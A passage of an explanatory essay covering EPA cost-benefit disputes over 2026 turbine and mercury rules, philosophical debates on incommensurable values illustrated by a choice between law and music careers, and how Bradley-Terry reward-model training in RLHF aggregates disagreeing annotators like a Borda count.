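In a petition asking EPA to reconsider, the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups argue that the missing figures affected the choice of controls. EPA had written that extra ammonia and other emissions decided the matter against catalytic reduction for small and medium turbines. The groups calculate that in 2032 the final rule would produce 178 fewer tons of ammonia than the proposal, but 2,363 more tons of nitrogen oxides.

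Comparing tons can't show whether the ammonia avoided matters more than the extra nitrogen oxides, because a ton of ammonia does more damage. At the values EPA used in 2024, the ammonia avoided would be worth $20 million or $41 million, and the extra nitrogen oxides would cost about $60 million or $206 million. The extra nitrogen oxides would therefore do more total harm on either estimate. But EPA also rejected the equipment because of its cost, and the proposal as a whole had a net loss on one of the two estimates. Putting a dollar value on the health effects would have weakened the argument about ammonia, but it might not have saved the proposal.

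The same check applies to the looser limit for efficient turbines. EPA's assumptions imply that each of these turbines, compared with a less efficient one, would save about $1.9 million of gas a year but emit about 117 more tons of nitrogen oxides. At the 2024 values, that pollution would do $3 million or $10 million of harm, either of which exceeds the value of the gas saved.

But burning less gas would also avoid roughly 29,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, worth nearly $8 million at EPA's 2024 value for carbon. Counting both effects, the looser limit does more good than harm on the lower health estimate, and about as much good as harm on the higher one. So restoring only the health figures would make this part of the rule look bad, but restoring the climate figures as well might justify it.

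### Is an unpriced benefit worth zero?

Legally, the net figure was never supposed to decide the turbine rule. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to base these limits on the best demonstrated technology, taking its cost into account. The act does not require EPA to weigh that cost against the dollar value of better health. Presidential orders require the cost-benefit analysis, but courts do not enforce those orders. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency had to consider cost before regulating toxic emissions from power plants, but did not require it to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage.

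EPA can therefore give weight to a benefit that has no price, as it did in 2024 when it tightened the limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) gives estimates for 2028 to 2037 of $790 million in costs, $260 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits. The estimated costs thus exceeded the priced benefits by $400 million. EPA adopted the rule anyway, citing unpriced benefits from reducing mercury and toxic metals, especially for people who eat a lot of fish.

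In February 2026 EPA repealed those limits. It reported $670 million in savings for power companies but did not assign a dollar value to the extra fine particles, ozone, mercury or carbon dioxide. The full analysis estimates that mercury emissions would be 23 percent higher in 2030 and 2035, but its dollar totals include only the savings.

Whether an unpriced benefit counts depends on the people making the decision. Officials accepted a loss in dollars for the sake of such a benefit in 2024, but did not give up a saving for it in 2026. Outsiders also find these judgments harder to challenge when there is no dollar figure for health. Arnold & Porter suggests that an agency might prefer to avoid such figures when they would show that a repeal's health losses exceed its savings.

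Environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the turbine rule in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). Health and environmental groups sued over the mercury repeal later that month. The turbine rule was still in place in July, when the EPA (2026) issued corrections to its text. Arnold & Porter think a court might examine the EPA's reasoning, but is very unlikely to rule that the act requires the agency to put a dollar value on the benefits of turbine rules.

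### Should anyone price a life?

Long before EPA's change, the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) that life, health and nature cannot be meaningfully priced in dollars. The amount people pay to avoid a small risk does not, in their view, show that others may impose it on them, and nobody can buy the right to kill someone at any price. Wages for dangerous work also reflect how few choices some workers have. Adding up dollars hides whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit.

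The law professor Cass Sunstein replies that agencies put a price on small risks, not on lives, and that people make such trade-offs every day. Suppose each resident of a town would pay $100 to remove a risk, but a regulation that removes it adds $200 to each resident's electricity bill. By their own judgment they are worse off, and the poorest may find the increase hardest to bear. Sunstein accepts that this argument works best when the people protected also pay. If a power company's shareholders pay instead, poor neighbours may gain from protection they could never have afforded.

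The economist Kip Viscusi adds that putting a price on life can protect people. In the early 1980s, White House officials blocked a rule requiring warning labels on dangerous workplace chemicals because its estimated costs exceeded its benefits. The Labor Department had valued deaths by lost earnings and medical bills. Viscusi used the value of a statistical life instead, which made the benefits about ten times as large, and the government issued the rule.

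The turbine rule tests one part of this dispute. Ackerman and Heinzerling wanted agencies to stop valuing health in dollars, and EPA has stopped doing so for the two pollutants that matter most here. But it still reports costs in dollars, and the change did not bring stricter limits. This supports Viscusi's view that a price can give health more influence. It also fits the warning in *Pricing the Priceless* that many analyses count all the costs but only some of the benefits, so that whatever lacks a price implicitly counts as zero. Ackerman and Heinzerling wanted agencies to set standards without weighing dollars against lives, not to stop pricing the benefits while still pricing the costs.

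The Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets national limits for common air pollutants such as fine particles. EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024. Under the Trump administration, EPA asked a court to strike down the new limit, partly because the agency had not considered the cost to businesses. The court refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot pollution*). In August, industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review the limit (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

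Even a limit set without regard to cost requires a decision about how much risk to allow. If fine particles are harmful at every level, any limit above zero allows some deaths. A right not to be exposed to any risk would rule out every gas turbine and most cars. A more plausible right would forbid risks above some level, or risks imposed on people who get nothing in return. The value of a statistical life can't determine that level, and a net figure doesn't show who gets nothing. Ackerman and Heinzerling's objections about rights and fairness therefore still apply even if Viscusi is correct that prices often lead to more protection. A deeper question is whether lives and money are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure can express the value of both.

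### Ranges, break-even points and weights

If EPA is concerned about false precision, it could publish a wide range. The proposal's two net results, a loss of $58.7 million and a gain of $340 million, are hard to mistake for a precise answer. Officials can also see from them which uncertainty matters most.

An analyst who doesn't trust any estimate of the benefits can still calculate how large they would have to be to justify a rule's cost. At $12.8 million per death, the proposal's $166 million cost equals the value of preventing about 13 deaths, ignoring side effects and illness. The final rule's savings equal the value of preventing about three to seven deaths. Officials could ask whether the rule is likely to cause or prevent more deaths than that, which is easier to judge than a list of emissions in tons. This calculation still uses the value of a statistical life, so it addresses doubts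 about the science but not objections to pricing lives.

Neither method shows who gains and who loses. Distributional weights address this by giving more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. One common formula divides a typical income by the person's income and raises the result to a power. With a typical income of $80,000 and a power of 1.4, a dollar counts as about $2.64 in Riverside and $0.38 in Hillside. Policy A, which helps the richer town, now has a net loss of about $41 million, and policy B has a net gain of about $72 million.

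The weights make an ethical judgment visible, since unweighted dollars already assume that a dollar matters equally to everyone. But someone has to choose the power, and with a power of zero the two policies tie again. Many economists would rather leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, which can target people by income more directly than a pollution rule can.

Weights can also double-count benefits when an analysis already values every death equally. For example, a poor household might pay only $40 to remove a risk that EPA values at $100. Using the average value has already raised the household's benefit, so applying the full weight to the $100 would raise it again. Weighting the household's costs avoids this problem because those are dollars it actually loses.

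US guidance on weights has changed twice since 2023. That year the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its instructions for cost-benefit analysis, including those on distributional analysis, as ExecutiveGov reported. The new version allowed agencies to use income weights and suggested a power of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw it and restore the 2003 version, which calls for a separate description of distributional effects and does not provide weights. EPA followed the 2003 version in its analysis of the final turbine rule. The analysis also quotes a 1993 presidential order directing agencies to consider "distributive impacts" and "equity" when they compare net benefits, but it does not estimate how the rule's health effects would be distributed between rich and poor people.

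## Choosing between two careers: values with no common scale

Cost-benefit analysis needs a common unit for health and money. Some philosophers think that certain values have no common unit, even for one person deciding about her own life. In 1986 Joseph Raz gave the example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose Nadia has this choice, and would earn more in law but find more creative satisfaction in music. She has thought hard about both careers, and neither seems better to her.

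### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common measure, but the options that offer them can still be comparable, meaning that they can be ranked. Andersson and Herlitz recount in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that the Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the diagonal of a square to its side. The diagonal is still longer than the side. Similarly, pay and creative satisfaction may have no common unit, but a thriving legal practice is a better career than playing the clarinet with no pupils and no concerts.

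Regret does not prove that options are incomparable either. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that even a clear choice can mean losing something irreplaceable. If law scored 80 and music 60, Nadia would know what to choose, but the 20-point gap would not show her what she was giving up.

Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" inconsistently. Raz treated them as synonyms, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to any two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. It is easier to call such options unranked and then ask why.

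### A raise of $1,000

Nadia does not think that the two careers are equally good. If she did, any improvement to one would make her prefer it to the other. Suppose we offer her a legal job that is the same as the original but pays $1,000 a year more. She prefers it to the original legal job, but she still doesn't prefer it to music.

This is the small-improvement argument, and versions of it go back to the 1950s. It shows that no single utility number for each career can represent Nadia's judgments:

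1. She prefers neither law nor music, so they must have the same number.
2. She prefers the better-paid legal job to the original one, so it must have a higher number than law.
3. It must therefore have a higher number than music, which implies a preference that she does not have.

The missing information does not always matter. If a careers adviser scores both original careers at 70, Nadia can pick either and lose nothing. But if the legal job then pays one dollar more, law will score higher, even though Nadia still doesn't prefer it.

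### Five explanations

Philosophers disagree about why options like these are unranked, and so about what a single number leaves out.

| Explanation | How law and music compare | What a single number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but Nadia doesn't know which | How unsure she is |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, and they are not equal | The fact that there is no ranking |
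| Parity | They are comparable, but in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal | The fourth relation |
| Vagueness | There is no definite answer, as when someone with thinning hair is neither clearly bald nor clearly not | The other answers that are just as acceptable |
| Full comparability | One is better or they are equal, though it may be vague which | No ranking, but perhaps the vagueness |

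The simplest explanation is that Nadia doesn't know enough. Nobody knows how a career will turn out, and if she knew more she might see that law was better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with a case in which the person choosing seems to lack no relevant information. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to say what she doesn't know. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that she may have forgotten the taste of the coffee by the time she drinks the tea, so Chang suggests comparing two dresses side by side instead.

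Chang also argues from how small a raise could reverse the ranking. Law would be worse than music at a low enough salary and better at a high enough one. If one career must always be better unless the two are exactly equal, then they tie at no more than one salary, and at some salary a one-dollar raise would take law from worse to better. Chang finds this hard to believe of two such different careers. But someone who blames ignorance can accept that this salary exists and say that nobody knows what it is.

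Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable, and that reason allows a person to choose either. Chang thinks they are comparable. If we repeatedly make the musical career slightly worse, by one concert a year each time, it eventually becomes clearly worse than law, and therefore comparable to it. Chang argues that such a small change in one respect cannot turn comparable options into incomparable ones. So if we restore the concerts one at a time, the careers must stay comparable all the way back to the original. Since neither of the original careers is better and they are not equal, they must be related in a fourth way, which Chang calls being "on a par".

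In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of the word "comparable". Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if we keep going, we end up with a single grain. Chang accepts that her principle has exceptions. Suppose we cannot compare two people's welfare, and one policy gives them 10 and 9 while another gives them 9 and 10. Neither policy is better. Raising the 9 in the second policy to 10 gives both people 10 and makes that policy better, so one small step has made incomparable options comparable. Chang thinks careers are different because we can balance pay against satisfaction, but she and Raz disagree about whether we can always do so.

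The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity differently. On his account, one career is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two careers are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Nadia could then have a complete ranking, with a number for each career, and a friend could have the opposite ranking, without either making a mistake. Each set of numbers would correctly describe one person's preferences but would not show that the opposite preferences were just as reasonable.

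The philosopher John Broome argues that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is. We could make it precise by deciding how much pay counts against creative satisfaction, and law would then be better than the other career, worse than it or equally good. But several weightings fit the meaning of "better" equally well, and they rank the careers differently.

Broome originally relied on the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y isn't better than X, then Y is definitely better. The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample in his own taste in holidays. He prefers large countries to ones that are not large, but otherwise does not care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France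 must be definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, so France must be definitely not large.

Broome's chapter in *Value Incommensurability* accepts the counterexample and defends the vagueness view in other ways. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, also defends it without the principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about unranked options. Chang objects that we can settle a borderline case of baldness with a coin toss, whereas people who disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo have something real to argue about.

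Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue from the logic of words such as "more" and "better" that if we can assess two things for some quality, one of them must have at least as much of it as the other. Some of their arguments start from the premise that anything good is better than anything that is not good. In Nadia's case, suppose the standard for a good career falls between the two legal jobs, so that only the better-paid one is good. If music is a good career, it is better than the original legal job. If it is not, the better-paid legal job is better than music. Either way, one of Nadia's judgments is wrong.

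A critic can reject the premise by arguing that a job might barely qualify as good because of its pay without being better than a very different job that narrowly fails to qualify. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) answers this group of arguments. Dorr and colleagues draw other controversial conclusions from their principle in a companion paper, and they acknowledge that critics may see these as further reasons to reject it. Their view is compatible with vagueness, since "law is better, music is better or they are equal" can be true even if it is vague which of the three holds.

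What Nadia should do next depends on which explanation is right. If she doesn't know enough about the careers, she can talk to more lawyers and musicians. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, she could know everything about both and still have to choose without a ranking.

### Several numbers instead of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that completeness was realistic. The mathematician Robert Aumann went further in 1962, calling it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He showed that without completeness, a single utility function can still give the preferred option in any ranked pair the higher number. But we can't recover the preferences from the numbers, because one of two unranked options may also have a higher number than the other.

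Using several utility functions avoids this problem. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) gives the exact condition: one option is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. Suppose that Nadia scores each career for pay and for creative satisfaction, and thinks that pay should count for somewhere between 40 and 60 percent of the total:

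| | Pay | Creative satisfaction | Total if pay counts for 60% | Total if pay counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 70 | 40 | 58 | 52 |
| Law with $1,000 more | 71 | 40 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Law with $20,000 more | 90 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Music | 40 | 70 | 52 | 58 |

The legal job with $1,000 more ranks above the original one on both totals, but one total puts both legal jobs above music and the other puts both below it. With $20,000 more, law ranks above music on both totals. In this example, a raise of $15,000 would be enough to put law ahead on both, and a pay cut of $10,000 would be enough to put music ahead. Any smaller raise or cut leaves the careers unranked. If Nadia averaged the two totals, law and music would both get 55, and an extra dollar would break the tie.

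Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that this method applies widely. A set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences among lotteries if those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, with a suitable version of continuity. She prefers one lottery to another only when its expected utility is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) compares this to a group whose members each have a complete ranking, but which ranks two options only when all the members agree.

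Someone still has to choose the functions. If Nadia allowed pay any weight from 0 to 100 percent, she would rank one career above another only if it were at least as good in both respects. Then no raise could make law better than music. The more weightings she allows, the fewer choices she can settle with this method.

Risk creates another difficulty, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) examines. Suppose a partnership at a leading law firm scores 80 and 40 on Nadia's two totals, a career as a soloist 40 and 80, and a teaching job 55 and 55. Neither the partnership nor the solo career is better than teaching on both totals. But a coin toss between them has an expected score of 60 on each, so the method ranks the toss above teaching. Nadia would then prefer the gamble even though she prefers neither of its possible outcomes to teaching. The paper argues for a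 theory that rules this out and rejects the independence axiom instead.

### Can someone exploit Nadia?

If rationality required Nadia to choose an option at least as good as every alternative, she could not choose rationally between law and music. Amartya Sen proposed a weaker rule, under which she may choose any option as long as no available alternative is better. Critics reply that this rule lets her lose money. If she starts with the better-paid legal job, she may swap it for music, and then swap music for the legal job at its original, lower salary. If she then pays $500 to get the better-paid job back, she has the job she started with and $500 less.

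This money pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences, in which the stamp collector wants to make every swap. The rule allows Nadia to make her first two swaps, but she doesn't prefer making either of them to keeping what she has.

Nadia could protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Edward McClennen defended the more general strategy of making a plan and sticking to it. But it is hard to explain why an earlier plan should matter if she now sees nothing wrong with the other option. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh points out that careers in particular reward people who stay in them, so constant switching defeats the purpose of choosing one. Chang argues that Nadia can give herself a new reason to remain a musician by committing to music. Broome answers that someone can still face unranked options after making all her commitments, and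 Chang accepts that people sometimes drift into an option without committing to it.

Broome once thought a person in Nadia's position might do nothing wrong, even though she ends up worse off than she could have been. He now thinks vagueness is a better answer. If pay counts for 60 percent, Nadia made a mistake when she gave up the better-paid legal job for music, and if it counts for 40 percent, her mistake was giving up music for the original legal job. Any exact ranking that puts the better-paid legal job above the original counts at least one of these swaps as a mistake. So she definitely did something wrong, although there may be no fact about which swap was wrong.

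People who reject the vagueness view can use a similar rule, which requires Nadia's choices, taken together, to make sense on at least one of her utility functions. She can then keep her incomplete preferences and avoid the loss, but what she may choose today depends on what she chose before.

### Hare's coin toss

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, found a problem that arises even in a single choice. Suppose that Nadia has to choose between two gambles on the same fair coin:

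| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | Law with $1,000 more | Music with $1,000 more |
| Gamble B | Music | Law |

Both gambles give her an even chance of each career, and gamble A adds $1,000 whatever happens. Hare concludes that she should choose A. But she also knows that she will not prefer A's prize to B's, however the coin lands. If it lands heads, A gives her the better-paid legal job and B gives her music. If it lands tails, A gives her better-paid music and B gives her law.

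We can defend choosing A by swapping the prizes in gamble B, so that heads gives Nadia law and tails gives her music. Since the coin is fair, the swap shouldn't change how good the gamble is. A's prize is now $1,000 better on both heads and tails. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports comparing gambles by their chances of good prizes in this way, even when some prizes are unranked. A also scores higher on both of Nadia's totals, by 55.6 to 55 if pay counts for 60 percent and by 55.4 to 55 if it counts for 40 percent.

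Others, including the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, argue that Nadia may choose either gamble. If she already knows she won't prefer A's prize once she sees the coin, it is unclear why she has to prefer A now. But anyone who says this has to say that swapping the prizes makes a difference, or reject some other step in the argument for A. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of plausible conditions like these.

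The problem cannot arise if Nadia ranks every pair of careers, which counts in favour of complete preferences. If she ranked music at least as high as the better-paid legal job, she would have to rank it above the original legal job. Otherwise, she would rank the better-paid legal job above music. Either way, A's prize would be better than B's on at least one side of the coin.

### Indifferent or unable to compare?

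A forced choice between two options cannot show whether someone is indifferent between them or unable to compare them. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most of them came close to maximizing a utility function, so a complete ranking with ties described them fairly well, and they were typically indifferent between more than three pairs of goods. But consumer goods may be easier to compare than careers. Someone who chooses two items might be unable to rank them rather than indifferent, which an experimenter could check by slightly improving one of them.

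Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer proposed another test in 2006, described in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018). They treat two options as incomparable for a person if she is willing to pay a small amount to postpone the decision. An indifferent person has no reason to pay. But someone who expects to learn more might also pay, so the test does not clearly separate incomparability from ignorance.

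The way an experimenter asks the question can also change the answer. The same survey describes systematic differences between choosing one of two options and "matching", in which a person might state the salary that would make two jobs equally good. People also express different preferences when the experimenter describes the same options differently. A number from either procedure can look like a settled preference even if the person had none before being asked.

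More recent evidence suggests that several utility functions may not be enough. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found choices under uncertainty that departed from both completeness and transitivity. Several utility functions can represent preferences that leave some options unranked, but not preferences that run in a cycle. According to the paper, nobody had tested a model of choice under uncertainty that allows both departures.

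### Refusing to trade

A raise of $20,000 made law better than music for Nadia, but some goods seem to have no such price. Raz imagined someone being offered a large sum to spend a month away from their spouse. Most people would be indignant at the offer rather than unsure whether to accept it. Raz argued that part of having this kind of companionship is refusing to treat it as something we could exchange for money.

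In Raz's view, someone who chooses the money over companionship has chosen a different kind of life, which may be fulfilling in other ways but cannot include this kind of relationship. He did not mean that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions, such as marriage, a person takes part in.

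The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that we sometimes have no good reason to compare the overall value of two goods. Suppose someone can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks this person should ask what she owes her mother and her friend, not which relationship is worth more. Chang replies that people sometimes have to make such comparisons.

Refusing to trade one thing for another is different from being unable to rank them. Someone who thinks any amount of companionship is better than any amount of money has a clear ranking and will never give up companionship for money. The same is true of someone who gives a right absolute priority over financial gain. Nadia cannot rank law and music, but she would trade music for law if the legal job paid enough.

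Using several utility functions does not capture a refusal to trade either. If every function gives money some weight, with no upper limit on how much it can add, a large enough offer will beat companionship on all of them. If one function gives money no weight, no offer can beat companionship on every function, but the offer and the relationship may then be unranked, and Sen's rule would allow a person to take the money. To guarantee a refusal, she needs a separate rule that excludes the offer before she scores anything. She can still rank the remaining options with a single number if she can compare them all.

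## One reward model trained on people who disagree

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, even when annotators disagree about which responses are better. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator picks A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. If A's score is 1 higher, the probability is 73 percent, and if it is 2 higher, 88 percent. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

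The developer fits the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. These are the scores with the lowest loss, a total to which each choice adds ln(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)). A choice adds 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that if one annotator who follows the formula makes all the choices, the fitted scores approach her own as the data grow. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe scores fitted to many people's pooled choices as those of a "mythical" user.

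Pooling makes sense if annotators are looking for the same correct answer and disagree only because some of them make mistakes, since their errors tend to cancel out. Halpern and colleagues note that the method has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. But if annotators want different things, fitting the scores combines their conflicting preferences, as an election does.

### A hidden Borda count

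Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons of responses to one prompt, pairs the responses at random and can give each one any score. The fitted scores then rank the responses exactly as the Borda count would. Ernst Zermelo found the central identity in 1929 while working on tournament results, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2024. The proof has three steps:

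1. Change one response's score slightly and leave the others alone. The loss changes in proportion to the difference between two averages: how often the formula predicts that this response will beat a random opponent, and how often it actually does.
2. At the lowest loss, no small change can help. The predicted and actual averages must therefore be equal for every response.
3. The predicted average rises with a response's own score. The same curve applies to every response, because they all face the same opponents (if we count a response's comparison with itself as half a win). So a response with a higher actual average must have a higher score.

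A response's actual average win rate is its Borda score on a different scale, because it gets one Borda point each time a ballot ranks it above another option.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with colours. Three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. These ballots have the same pattern as those on which the park beat the library. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them, with green's score set to 0, gives:

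| | Wins against the other two | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40% against blue, 100% against green | 70% | 1.55 |
| Blue | 60% against red, 60% against green | 60% | 1.24 |
| Green | 0% against red, 40% against blue | 20% | 0 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people rank blue first. The formula predicts from these scores that 58 percent of people will pick red over blue, but only 40 percent do. The scores match each colour's average, but not the comparisons between pairs of colours.

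Red may still be a good choice. Nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. A company with one chatbot for everyone might want responses that few people dislike. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over narrower but deeper support. Critics of the Borda count say it can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

A town council can debate these arguments before it adopts the Borda count, but a developer who picks the usual loss function may not realize that it is a voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that many machine-learning systems combine people's preferences without anyone examining the ethical choice involved.

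### Slight preferences and strong ones

Suppose 60 percent of annotators value response A at 1 and response B at 0.9. The other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But A's average value is 0.60, while B's is 0.94.

Inconsistent choices can reveal some of the missing information about how strong people's preferences are. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B, while someone who strongly prefers B will hardly ever pick A. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, using that person's own values multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick what they value more.

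If β is 10, the majority pick A only 73 percent of the time. A then wins 44 percent of all comparisons, and B gets the higher score. If β is 20, the majority pick A 88 percent of the time, and A wins 53 percent of all comparisons. A gets the higher score again, so more reliable annotators have led to a worse result.

At a β of about 16, each response wins half the time. The same would happen if everyone valued them equally, or if half the annotators loved A and the other half loved B. A developer who sees only the 50 percent win rate therefore cannot tell whether B is better on average or how much people disagree.

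More data of the same kind would not help. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the average of the annotators' scores. Any algorithm's error can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two annotators.

### Three responses in a cycle

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example in which two thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. The town councillors split in the same proportions over the library, the park and the pool.

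The formula gives a probability of two thirds only when the preferred response scores ln 2, or about 0.69, more than the other. The first response would have to score 0.69 more than the second, the second 0.69 more than the third, and the third 0.69 more than the first. These gaps add up to 2.08, but for any set of scores the three gaps must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once, so no set of scores can give all three probabilities.

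The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the formula predicts an even split for every pair. The scores don't show the cycle and look as if nobody had a preference.

Preferences can be impossible to fit even without a cycle. In the colour example, blue beats both other colours by a majority, but no scores match all the percentages. The formula gives red a win rate near 100 percent over green only if their scores are very far apart, and blue's score then can't be close to both, as its own percentages require.

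### What the representation hides

In practice, a language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the reward model calculates the score from that list. If two responses have the same representation, they get the same score.

Dong and colleagues split the reward model's error into two parts. The embedding loss is the error from treating different responses as if they were the same. The agreement cost is the error that remains because no scores can match people's preferences among the responses the representation does distinguish.

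Suppose the representations of the three responses in the cycle are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first number has to give the first and third responses equal scores, although two thirds of annotators prefer the third. If we average over the responses that share a first number, every comparison is an even split. Equal scores for all three responses fit that perfectly, so all the error is embedding loss.

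A reward model that uses both numbers can tell the responses apart, but it still can't represent the cycle. All the error is now agreement cost, but the total error is the same because equal scores were the best fit in both cases.

Dong and colleagues then measured the two parts on three sets of human preferences: joke ratings from the Jester dataset, rankings of sushi types, and judgments of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. They turned these into pairwise preferences and used an existing language model to represent each item in varying detail. On all three datasets, more detail reduced the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they take as evidence that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

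The last conclusion needs qualifying. A reward model can ignore any detail added to its representation, so with a perfect fit, added detail never raises the lowest achievable total error. If the total rose in the experiments, the cause must be how the researchers built the representations or fitted the scores. It is better established that some error will remain however rich the representation becomes.

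Training the representation and the reward model together may not help either. Dong and colleagues prove that neither part of the error is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. In a ten-round simulation, the total error grew.

### Near-copies

Removing the pool from the council's ballots changed the Borda winner, and adding near-copies of an option can also change it. Suppose a language model offers the five people four almost identical shades of blue instead of one, and people are evenly split between the shades. Red wins 40 percent of its comparisons with each blue and all of its comparisons with green, for an average of 52 percent. Each blue wins 60 percent against red, 60 percent against green and 50 percent against each of the other three blues, for an average of 54 percent. Each blue now scores higher than red, although nobody has changed their mind about any colour.

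Language models often phrase the same answer in several ways, so near-copies can easily end up in training data. Someone could also add them on purpose to change the scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to near-copies, no matter how little they differ from the original.

They also tested this on the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who placed different weight on food, art and romance. With the original data, the reward model gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. After the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art scored highest.

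Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response in the loss by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies then share roughly the weight that one of them would have alone. In a simple case, the possible responses fill a square and three of its corners are in the data. One corner has a weight of 0.375. Adding a point right beside it raises the combined weight to 0.42, and the other two weights fall slightly. In the Paris experiment, this method gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-copies.

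Someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between two responses. A program may rate two medical answers as nearly identical if they differ only by the word "not", but annotators would care very much which one the chatbot gave. The experiment also used simulated annotators and a single prompt, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

### A unanimous preference reversed

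If the developer can choose each score freely, Bradley-Terry training never reverses a preference that every annotator shares, because it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, which always preserves such preferences. But a model that calculates scores from features of the response can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

Suppose a reward model scores responses by multiplying their detail by one weight and their warmth by another, then adding the results. Among the annotators, 60 percent like detail and mildly dislike warmth, with weights of 2 and −1. The other 40 percent have weights of −1 and 2. They compare two responses to each of three prompts:

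| | How the first response differs | Annotators who pick it | Its lead in fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 units more detail | 60% | 0.46 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 unit more warmth | 40% | −0.20 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.1 units more of both | 100% | −0.01 |

The fitted weights are 0.11 for detail and −0.20 for warmth. For the third prompt, the reward model gives a lower score to the response that every annotator picked.

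This happens because the loss depends on the percentages as well as on which response wins. Only 60 percent of annotators preferred the response with four extra units of detail, so the weight on detail has to be small. One unit of warmth produced an equally uneven split in the other direction, so the weight on warmth has to be larger. The unanimous comparison has little influence because the two responses are so similar. A reward model of this form could have ranked the responses correctly, since weights of 2 and −1 would have put the majority's choice first for all three prompts.

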